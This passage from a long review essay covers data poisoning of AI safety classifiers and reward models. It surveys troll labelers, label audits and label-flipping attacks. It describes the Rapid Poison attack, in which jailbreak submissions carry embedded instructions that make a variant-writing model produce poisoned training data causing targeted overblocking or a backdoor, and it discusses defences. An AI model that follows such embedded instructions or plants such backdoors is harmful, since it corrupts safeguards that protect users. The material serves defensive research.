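Screening becomes easier once somebody has found a planted example. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cleaned a set of 50,000 images that contained 500 planted ones, starting from just 22 verified images. Twenty of these were clean, two from each of the ten classes, and two were planted. The method converts each image into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to each verified image. It then calculates a suspicion score:

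*g* = Σ *g*(*j*) · exp(τ · *s*(*j*)) / Σ exp(τ · *s*(*j*))

Here *s*(*j*) is the similarity to verified image *j*, and *g*(*j*) is 1 if that image is planted and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much more the closest matches count than the others. The method deletes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

For example, with τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both planted images and 0.5 to all the clean ones scores about 0.83. The method therefore deletes it, even though it is compared with ten times as many clean images as planted ones. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.65, it would score about 0.41 and the method would keep it.

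In tests against three kinds of attack, the method found at least 480 of the 500 planted images on average and deleted no more than 2% of the dataset. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between a third and a half of the deleted images were harmless, which is a small loss in a set of 50,000.

The method did less well against backdoors. Four backdoor attacks succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time without a defence, and between 13% and 46% of the time after cleaning. On a second image collection, the method found 126 of 250 planted images. Han and colleagues tested only images and didn't test the method against attackers who adapt to it. For instance, an attacker could make the planted examples less alike, though each might then have less effect.

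The method also depends on correct verification, which is hard when the changes are subtle. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the planted images whose labels were correct. In the same study, one planted image in a reference set of 100 supposedly clean images made an established detector perform worse than chance. A small set checked thoroughly by experts may therefore be more useful than a large one checked quickly by volunteers.

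In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a filter that needs no verified examples. They reason that planted examples can each look normal but must push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so the examples will tend to share something, such as a repeated piece of text or an unusual pairing of text and image. Ramachandran similarly argued that hijacked email accounts can't vote as a group without showing signs of coordination.

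The filter ranks pairs of images and texts by several such signs and removes those that rank high on more than one. Across 19 test attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Some attackers who knew how the filter worked got past it. The filter also deleted examples from collections that contained no planted ones, so a project that used it routinely would lose honest contributions even without an attack.

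## Safety labels from a crowd that includes trolls

A company that runs a chatbot usually knows which account sent each piece of feedback, so it can check the person as well as the example. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), when they were preparing to improve a public chatbot with its users' reactions. They studied a classifier that learns from users who label messages as safe or unsafe. They call honest users helpers and users who give bad labels trolls. Trolls mostly mislabel messages on purpose, but sometimes out of laziness.

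### Six kinds of troll

The researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages that paid workers had written and labelled for an earlier project. Half of the messages were deliberately hard to judge, such as unsafe text without any swear words. Ju and colleagues divided messages among imaginary users, about ten each, and changed some labels to imitate trolls:

- A standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.
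- A master troll does the same but sends hard messages.
- A lazy troll often picks a label at random, so many of the labels are right by luck.
- A safe troll calls everything safe.
- An unsafe troll calls everything unsafe.
- A gaslight troll sends only hard, unsafe messages and calls them all safe.

Each experiment used 200 labels for training, half of them from trolls. With standard trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels were false. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%.

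### Checking the label or the user

Most of the defences begin with cross-validation. The program splits the labels into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and compares the model's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until it has checked every label.

Example-based defences judge each label separately and delete or flip those the model disagrees with. Soft bootstrapping keeps every example but trains the classifier on a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction.

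User-based defences look at everything a user has labelled. The simplest deletes all the labels of any user with whom the model disagrees too often. A combined method deletes the worst users entirely and removes only the suspicious labels from everyone else. A third, called Soft PURR, gives each label a score:

score = α · *f* + (1 − α) · *g*

Here *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average probability it assigns to the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.4, α is 0.5, and the program deletes labels that score below 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, this label scores 0.65 and the program keeps it. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.3 and the program deletes it.

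The table shows the classifier's error rate with each defence. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the researchers could remove every false label and nothing else.

| Kind of troll | No defence | Delete suspicious labels | Soft bootstrapping | Delete suspicious users | Delete both | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
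| Standard | 31% | 19% | 24% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 28% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 21% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method did best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the gaslight troll. Removing all of a user's labels was too crude, because even a standard troll labels a fifth of the messages correctly.

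The combined method also deleted many correct labels. Against standard trolls it found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it deleted were false. At these rates, if 40% of 200 labels were false, the method would delete about 123 labels, 57 of them correct, and about 18% of the remaining 77 would be false. That is a good trade when half the users are trolls, but when there were none, the method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

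### When a user's record misleads

Against gaslight trolls, no defence did better than ordinary training, and most made the classifier worse. Deleting suspicious users removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' labels and none of the helpers', yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of such hard messages. They don't explain why removing so many false labels increased the error rate.

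A later finding suggests why hard messages get past this kind of check. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only which words occur, not their order, could predict the labels in public safety datasets. A model trained on such data may rely heavily on telltale words, so if a troll labels a politely worded threat as safe, the model may classify it as safe too.

User-based defences also need enough labels from each person. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the program deletes any user it contradicts on more than half of their labels. It will contradict an honest user's label 20% of the time. For a standard troll, the figure is 68%:

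0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the model's mistakes are independent of each other, the results depend on the number of labels like this:

| Labels per user | Trolls deleted | Honest users deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 20% |
| 3 | 76% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 97% | less than 0.01% |

When a new account has submitted only one label, the program can judge the user only by that label. Someone who opens a new account for every few false labels can therefore keep the program from gathering much evidence about any one account.

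A troll can instead avoid detection by first building a long record of correct labels, as spammers can when a filter trusts people with a good reporting history. If a troll labels 90 messages correctly and then mislabels ten, the same model would contradict about 18 of the correct labels and eight of the false ones, or 26 in all. It would contradict about 20 of an honest user's 100 labels, but roughly 9% of honest users would have at least 26 contradicted by chance. SafetyMix doesn't test this, because its trolls behave the same way throughout.

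The benchmark is small, its trolls are artificial, and it covers only one round of training. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate if a chatbot kept learning from feedback that earlier versions had helped to filter.

### What BlenderBot 3's users reported

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude" (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Shuster and colleagues planned to filter this feedback with user-based methods before training on it.

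Ju and colleagues had first tried their methods on 527 messages that people had written to the chatbot. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and the researchers checked the results against paid workers' judgments. Soft PURR found bad messages more accurately than a method that considered each message alone. However, the messages carried no labels from users, so this tested how well the methods find people who write bad messages.

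*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) examines user feedback in 227,637 conversations up to mid-November 2022. About 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one reaction. Those conversations averaged only two or three reactions each, which is very little evidence for judging a person's reliability.

Three paid workers rated each message in a sample, and the majority decided whether it was good or bad.

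| User's reaction to the chatbot's message | Messages | Share of the sample rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% |

The workers thought nearly half of the messages that users had reported as inappropriate were fine. A developer who trained a safety classifier directly on these reports would teach it to block many acceptable replies. But the workers may not have been right every time, and a message that three workers find harmless may still offend a user.

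Most of the disagreement probably didn't come from trolls. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In these conversations, the workers rated 50% of the supposedly inappropriate replies as good, compared with 44% in ordinary conversations. The researchers concluded that much of the feedback was genuine even when the conversation was hostile.

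Filtering out feedback from unreliable users made little difference. A classifier trained on 94,428 reactions from the public judged replies correctly 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. On a separate safety test, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 79.7%. A classifier trained instead on 22,928 labels from paid workers scored 88.8% on the first test and 90.4% on the safety test. Adding the filtered public feedback to the paid labels raised the first score to 89.2% but lowered the safety score to 87.6%.

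The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because workers of the same kind also supplied the correct answers for the first test. Even so, the filter had only a small effect, whereas the best user-based method in SafetyMix cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. If few people lied and many disagreed or clicked carelessly, the filter had few trolls to remove.

The number of hostile users also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta tested the chatbot on people who arrived through a small advertising campaign, and they were much less hostile. After news coverage, many users wanted to discuss politics or Meta's chief executive. An earlier Meta project collected conversations through a text adventure game that gave players points for staying in character, and most players behaved well.

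### How open datasets got their labels

In many open safety datasets, the public writes the messages but a smaller team or a language model labels them. A troll can write messages that the classifier learns from, but has to trick the labeler into mislabeling them. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained safety classifiers on two such datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used both and a third, ToxicChat.

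ToxicChat contains 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, report that four researchers did the labelling themselves. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96.11% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 7.22% of the messages were toxic. Two people who each called that share toxic at random would agree on most of the rest:

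0.0722² + 0.9278² ≈ 0.866

Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs of researchers, ToxicChat's kappa is about 0.71.

To save work, the team let an automatic filter label 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages as non-toxic without anyone reading them. In the trial, this would have missed one toxic message in 48. Two people read each of the other messages and settled any disagreements through discussion. The team then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed.

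For *Aegis2.0* (2025), 12 annotators gave each conversation at least three labels, and a separate team audited 10% to 15% of each batch. Agreement was about 74%. The annotators judged whole conversations, so a harmful question followed by a polite refusal could count as unsafe. The project therefore used a panel of language models to judge whether the chatbot's reply itself was harmful.

WildGuardMix relies more heavily on a language model. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled its training examples and people labelled the test examples. Using GPT-4 for the training labels prevents a hostile annotator from changing them, but the classifier learns GPT-4's mistakes.

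Contest data may get even less checking. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that the organisers of HackAPrompt, a competition to trick language models, released the entries exactly as collected. Some participants had sent the same text repeatedly or typed random characters, and nobody read the entire collection. The labels record whether an attempt succeeded, so an entry marked as a failure may still be a genuine attack.

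### What later audits found

*CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked samples from ToxicChat and from BeaverTails, another widely used collection. Its three auditors changed a label only if they all agreed. They changed 39 of 270 labels (14.44%) in the ToxicChat sample and 22 of 150 (14.67%) in the BeaverTails sample.

These figures aren't simple error rates, because the CourtGuard team partly attributed the changes in ToxicChat to different definitions of harm. In another dataset, the team found an answer labelled "safe" that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. The answer breaks a policy against misleading health information, but it contains nothing abusive, so an annotator looking for toxic language could have labelled it correctly by the standard in use.

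For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts that were especially difficult for a classifier. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. When two people labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55, which means they agreed about 78% of the time if safe and harmful prompts were equally common. On that assumption, people agreed with each other only a little more often than with the original labels, so many of the mismatches may be prompts without an obvious answer.

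*GLiGuard* (2026) similarly attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent mistakes to doubtful labels. Developers have an interest in reaching that conclusion about their own product, so independent audits are more convincing.

Labels can also become wrong when someone reuses them for a new purpose. In two collections of paired answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, annotators marked which answer they preferred. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check whether the answers were safe. The model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because the annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. Anyone who treated the original choices as safety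 labels would introduce thousands of errors, even if every annotator had been honest.

### Deliberately wrong labels in recent experiments

*SAFER* (2025) tested what dishonest annotators could do to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, by flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the preferences in a training set. Flipping preferences that mattered for safety made the reward model much worse at recognising safe answers, especially at 5%. Its scores for ordinary conversation held steady, so a general quality test would miss the damage.

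*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an annotator who can change labels but not the text, which it calls arguably the most realistic attacker. It gives a method for replacing one set of false labels with a smaller set that has the same effect on the reward model. The number of false labels therefore doesn't reliably indicate the damage. This weakens user-based defences in particular, because an annotator who needs fewer false labels can keep a better record.

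False feedback can affect an AI moderator even when the model isn't trained on it. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), two language models judged whether posts were hateful, then reconsidered after reading an objection written in the style of an annotator. Objections that argued for the wrong label lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, while those that argued for the right one raised it by 15. A platform that lets its moderator reconsider after a complaint could therefore lose more accuracy to dishonest users than it gains from honest ones.

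### Malice, carelessness and honest disagreement

Even annotators with no reason to lie disagree often. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled part of BeaverTails, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. A troll who gave false labels no more often than that could be hard to tell from an ordinary annotator.

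The researchers developed a way to infer each annotator's unwritten rules from their labels alone. A program first identifies the subjects in each text, such as weapons or a refusal to answer. It then searches for simple combinations of subjects that predict when the annotator will call a text unsafe.

They applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's question was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't clearly address. The program also found differences between age groups and between people with more and less education. Better instructions can correct the misunderstanding, but the project has to decide whether changing the subject is acceptable. A majority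 vote produces a label in both cases, but it doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because some misunderstood the task or because the instructions were unclear.

Careless annotators are often the easiest to detect. Someone who clicks at random will contradict their earlier answers if the same message appears again, and will fail questions with known answers. Meta's researchers used questions with known answers to exclude unreliable paid workers. A malicious annotator can pass the same tests by answering the obvious questions correctly and lying only about a chosen subject.

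Malice and honest disagreement can produce identical labels. Oesterling and colleagues tested their method by instructing one artificial annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and it identified both rules correctly. But a person who sincerely considers talk of weapons harmless would produce the same pattern of labels as someone who wanted the classifier to ignore it. Other evidence might distinguish them, such as several new accounts following the same unusual rule, though people who share a culture or profession could also look coordinated.

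All these comparisons require each annotator's labels. DICES includes them, but many datasets provide only one final label per example. An auditor can still find doubtful labels in such a dataset, but can't tell whether they came from one person or from many.

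## Jailbreak classifiers retrained on attacks sent in by users

A company can avoid wrong labels from users by labelling its training examples itself, but outsiders may still write the examples. This happens when a company collects jailbreaks that got past its safety classifier and retrains the classifier on them. The company usually has only a few examples of a new kind of jailbreak, so it uses another language model to write many more in the same style. That model can also turn one bad submission into many bad training examples.

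### How rapid response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this method in *Rapid Response* (2024) because attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of their release. A company using it looks for jailbreaks that have succeeded and has a language model write variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The company then trains its classifier on the variants and on a set of harmless queries.

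The researchers took one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per kind. They used the variants to retrain Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Without the variants, 12% of attacks still succeeded after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants.

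Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns similar to the rules in Agent Threat Rules. The patterns worked well against the kinds of attack they were based on, but much less well than the retrained classifier against altered versions of those attacks.

The researchers warned that attackers who knew about rapid response might find ways to exploit it, and left that question to later work.

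### Rapid response at Anthropic

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tested rapid response on classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic learns about jailbreaks from its own monitoring, from hired testers and from contractors who watch forums and black markets. It also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak that works on a wide range of dangerous questions.

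To test retraining, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break its classifiers and split them by date. Training on variants of the older half reduced the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

Even without poisoning, the retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. Its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this.

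A similar case in June 2026 involved Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make it find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The announcement doesn't mention whether a model wrote variants of the reported attack. Earlier that month, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

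Overblocking can take much longer to correct than to cause. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier designed to block almost all biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A company with a poisoned classifier would first have to find out why it was blocking so much, which Anthropic knew from the start.

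### How 18 submissions become 1% of the training data

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could poison a classifier by sending in jailbreaks. The malicious submissions contained instructions for the model that writes the variants.

The researchers built their own version of the system, using Google's Gemini models to write the variants and training Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta classifier, on them. They began with 900 submissions, 300 for each of three kinds of jailbreak. Gemini wrote 1,000 variants of each kind, and the researchers added 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for a total of 6,000 training examples.

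On average, each submission led to

3,000 / 900 ≈ 3.33 variants

so 18 bad submissions led to about

18 × 3.33 ≈ 60 variants

60 / 6,000 = 1% of the training set

The program used each submission three or four times, so the exact number could be anywhere from 54 to 72. Huang and colleagues treat 1% as an upper bound because Gemini didn't always follow the embedded instructions.

In their closing discussion, they claim that a single submission expands into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their experiment it expanded into three or four. The larger figure is realistic when a jailbreak is new and the company has seen it only a few times. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the model always writes 1,000 variants of each kind of jailbreak, as in both studies' main experiments.

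| Submissions of one kind | Variants per submission | Bad submissions needed for about 60 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

A company that waits for more submissions before retraining reduces the influence of each one, but the jailbreak keeps working in the meantime. The company could also write fewer variants of each attack when it has few submissions, though Peng and colleagues found that the classifier then misses more attacks.

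### Harmless questions that the poisoned classifier rejected

The system labels everything the variant-writing model produces as a jailbreak. When the embedded instructions led the model to write harmless text, the system gave that text the same label, and the classifier learned to treat an ordinary subject as a sign of an attack.

Huang and colleagues targeted five subjects, one at a time, and tested each poisoned classifier on harmless exam questions. Poisoned examples made up at most 1% of the training data.

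| Targeted subject | Harmless questions rejected |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |
| Average | 77.8% |

The poisoned classifiers rejected an average of 4.7% of questions on subjects the researchers hadn't targeted. Poisoning aimed at econometrics was an exception, because it also affected related subjects such as machine learning. Without poisoning, the classifier rejected almost no questions on any subject. The attack and the test used the same collection of exam questions, so the rejection rate might be lower for questions that working lawyers ask.

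The researchers could also make a classifier reject prompts that had a particular format or mentioned a particular name. One poisoned classifier rejected every multiple-choice question in the test. Another rejected 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude. Someone could use this to block questions that mention a competitor. Making a classifier reject everything was harder. With 5% of the data poisoned, the classifier rejected 39% to 50% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning.

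In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests containing a feature they had chosen.

A general test can easily miss targeted overblocking. When the researchers targeted programming tasks, the classifier rejected all of them but none of the ordinary WildChat queries. Suppose one in 200 of a chatbot's users asks about professional law. Rejecting 98% of their questions would raise the overall false-positive rate by only about half a percentage point:

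0.98 / 200 ≈ 0.5%

Peng and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on ordinary queries steady, but that wouldn't reveal a problem confined to one subject. User complaints might not reveal it quickly either, because Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless security requests as a safety margin, so its staff already expect some complaints about them.

### What the defences stopped

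Checking that each submission was really a jailbreak did not protect against poisoning. Huang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether submissions were harmful, and it classified 97% of the poisoned ones and 90% of the ordinary ones as harmful. The poisoned submissions were also about as likely as the ordinary ones to request the harmful content they were meant to request.

Screening for embedded instructions worked better. A second language model inspected each submission before the variant-writing model received it. It missed 10.3% of the bad submissions and flagged 3.8% of the good ones. At those rates, about two of the 18 bad submissions would get through and produce around six training examples. To get 18 past the screen, an attacker would have to send about 175:

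18 / 0.103 ≈ 175

The screen would also flag about 34 of the 882 good submissions, about twice as many as the 16 bad ones it would catch. A company could have someone read the 50 flagged submissions instead of all 900. Some types of bad submission were harder to recognise, and the screen missed 24.1% of the type aimed at programming tasks.

The researchers also tried to save flagged submissions by cutting out the suspicious part. In 35% of cases this left nothing, and in 56% it left traces of the embedded instructions. Discarding the whole submission is simpler, but that is a drawback when it is one of very few examples of a new jailbreak.

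The other defence replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore instructions embedded in the text it is working on. The rejection rate for questions on professional law fell from 98% to zero. However, the researchers used fixed, handwritten attacks and didn't adapt them to this model. They cite other studies in which adaptive attackers got past SecAlign. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues called both defences effective against the attack, but warned that a stronger, adaptive attacker could do much better.

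Most of the overblocking depended on the embedded instructions. In the tests that targeted names, submissions without these instructions made the classifier reject only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions. A company that blocked every embedded instruction would therefore remove most of the danger.

### Do speed, generalisation and robustness conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and withstand manipulated training data all at once. They present this as a consequence of their findings, but they don't prove it or report an experiment that measures all three.

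If the conflict were unavoidable, every gain in robustness would reduce speed or the ability to generalise. The test of SecAlign doesn't demonstrate either effect. The researchers expect a specialised model to write less useful variants, but the older study suggests the loss could be modest. Peng and colleagues compared variant-writing models of very different sizes. With variants from the strongest model, about 40% fewer attacks succeeded than with variants from the weakest. SecAlign has 70 billion parameters, the same number as the Llama model that wrote the variants in their main experiment.

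A company could also check the variants themselves. Law questions labelled as jailbreaks should be easy to spot, because they contain nothing harmful. Huang and colleagues suggest such a filter but don't report testing it. The model they used as a judge failed to recognise 10% of ordinary jailbreaks as harmful, so a filter based on that model might discard a similar share of good variants.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes this kind of check. The security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update the classifier in one of its products. Staff first confirm that a new threat is real and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and another step checks that each label is right. For a new harmful subject, the harmless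 examples cover that subject too, so the classifier can't simply learn to reject the subject.

Every update to Sangfor's system involved both people and automatic checks. A full update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. After the update for requests that promote gambling, the classifier caught 99% of the harmful requests in the test, up from 43%, and its false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. After another update, for jailbreaks based on role-play, the false-positive rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%.

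Ming and colleagues believe that human confirmation keeps the system "hard to poison", but they don't report any attempt to poison it, so its robustness remains unknown. If 30 examples lead to 2,000 harmful training examples, each one accounts for an average of 67, so a single bad example that staff overlooked could have a large effect. But Sangfor trains each new version from the same original model instead of updating the previous one, so it can discard a bad round completely once somebody notices the problem.

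Testing each subject separately would also make targeted overblocking easier to notice. High school biology was the least affected of the five subjects, and that classifier still rejected 47% of the questions. If it judged each question independently, the chance that it would accept ten harmless ones in a row would be

0.53^10 ≈ 0.2%

A test with ten questions on each of 100 subjects would have 1,000 questions, which should fit easily into the time Anthropic allows for evaluation. An attacker could still choose something the test doesn't cover, such as the name of a small company.

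All these checks take time, and some discard useful data, but the measured effects so far are hours of delay and the loss of a few per cent of submissions. This is a much weaker conflict than the one Huang and colleagues describe. No published test shows that the checks would stop an attacker who had studied them.

The delay matters most for dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed grading reports by how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easily others could find and use it. It plans to start preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. Less serious reports could wait for a fuller check. An attacker who wanted to rush the company would need a dangerous jailbreak and would have to reveal it in the report.

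### A simulated system and no public reply

Huang and colleagues attacked a simulation, not a working product. They describe rapid response as part of Anthropic's production safeguards, but in its 2025 report Anthropic says only that it can use the method, and gives test results. Anthropic doesn't say how often it retrains on outside submissions or how it checks them, and the public version of the report omits some confidential details.

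Getting 18 bad submissions into a real system may be harder than the simulation suggests. The researchers' judge only read each submission, whereas Anthropic's bounty programme pays for jailbreaks that work. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. But an attacker might not need the bounty programme, because Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic. A prompt that succeeded only once could enter the training data without anyone submitting it.

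A company's training set may be much larger than 6,000 examples, which would make 60 bad ones a far smaller share. That may offer little protection, given that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could likewise plant a backdoor in the type of classifier that Anthropic uses, regardless of the size of the training set. The team, which included Anthropic fellows, also found that planting a backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust in some conditions, which might help a defender notice the backdoor.

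That study is the closest to a response from an AI company, but it appeared in April 2026, before the full version of *Rapid Poison*, and it concerns backdoors, not overblocking. No company appears to have replied publicly to Huang and colleagues. One of the paper's five authors lists an affiliation with Anthropic and another with Google DeepMind. The researchers say they notified the organisations they thought might be affected and received approval to publish, but they don't name those organisations or say whether any of them changed its system.

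## A review procedure for community safety rules and data

In a hypothetical example, an open project publishes rules and training examples for language-model filters. Several companies copy its rules automatically, and some train classifiers on its examples. Five volunteers have permission to accept changes.

A contributor reports a new jailbreak that presents a harmful request as part of a court transcript. She submits a rule that matches a phrase common in such prompts, along with 60 training examples labelled "not allowed". She may be honest, careless or hostile. The rule could block lawyers who paste real transcripts into a chatbot, and the examples could teach a classifier to block them too.

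The project puts her submission through eight steps. Nobody has tested them as a single procedure, and the costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Main error it catches | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of origin | Files altered after approval | Minutes | Common in software, effect on safety lists unmeasured |
| Independent evidence | Staged or mistaken reports | One or two hours | Documented cases of false evidence |
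| Second reviewer | Mistakes or malice by one maintainer | Under an hour of a second person's time | Common in software, with known failures |
| Waiting period | Bad entries that someone notices within days | Seven days | Ten past attacks on software |
| Tests | Overbroad rules and known kinds of blind spot | Computing time and upkeep of the test sets | Calculation and experiments |
| Staged release | Errors that appear only in real use | About a week | Common in software, untested against poisoning |
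| Expiry | Rules that have become wrong | A recheck every year | Past failures of old rules, untested for AI filters |
| Appeal | False positives that the other steps missed | Hours per complaint | Email blocklist practice, untested for AI filters |

### Where the submission and its evidence come from

The project records which account sent the submission and stores a hash of each file, which would reveal any change made after approval. Similarly, a working draft of the *Source requirements* for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of security standards for software projects, requires tamper-resistant records of who made each change, when, and which checks applied.

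These records don't prove that a contributor is honest or has only one account. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, suggest requiring digital proof of identity when a contributor becomes a maintainer. Maintainers of the Linux distribution Debian meet in person and check identity documents before they vouch for each other's cryptographic keys. But an attacker can use a stolen identity, and a public name can expose someone who works on a sensitive project to reprisals. As an untested compromise, the imagined project accepts pseudonyms from contributors and asks only maintainers to prove their identity, privately, to an outside organisation.

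A maintainer then tries the reported jailbreak on a model and looks for the same trick in a source the contributor doesn't control, such as a company's own traffic. Sangfor's staff need about two hours for similar work, so the time in the table is realistic. This step would have stopped many of the false reports against email servers and Tor relays, which succeeded with only one kind of evidence that was easy to stage.

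However, it only establishes that the problem is real. A hostile contributor can report a genuine jailbreak and propose a rule that blocks far too much. Examples can also contain instructions aimed at a model that will later write variants of them, so the project screens for these instructions separately.

### Two people approve every change

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added standards for writing and reviewing source code. At the highest level of the draft requirements, two trusted people must approve the final version of each change, so a contributor can't get a narrow rule approved and widen it afterwards. If reading an example takes half a minute, each reviewer needs half an hour for the 60 examples and a few more minutes for the rule.

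An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists ways this can fail. The two reviewers may be working together, or one person may control both accounts. A reviewer may also approve a change without reading it, or miss a harmful change that looks innocent, and the document gives no remedy for either of these last two failures.

The project could choose two reviewers with opposite interests. One might work for a company whose customers complain about overblocking, and the other on a team that handles attacks the filter misses. Each would have a reason to look for errors the other might overlook. Nobody appears to have tested this for safety rules, but a much larger system applies a similar idea to fact-checking.

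### Agreement between people who usually disagree

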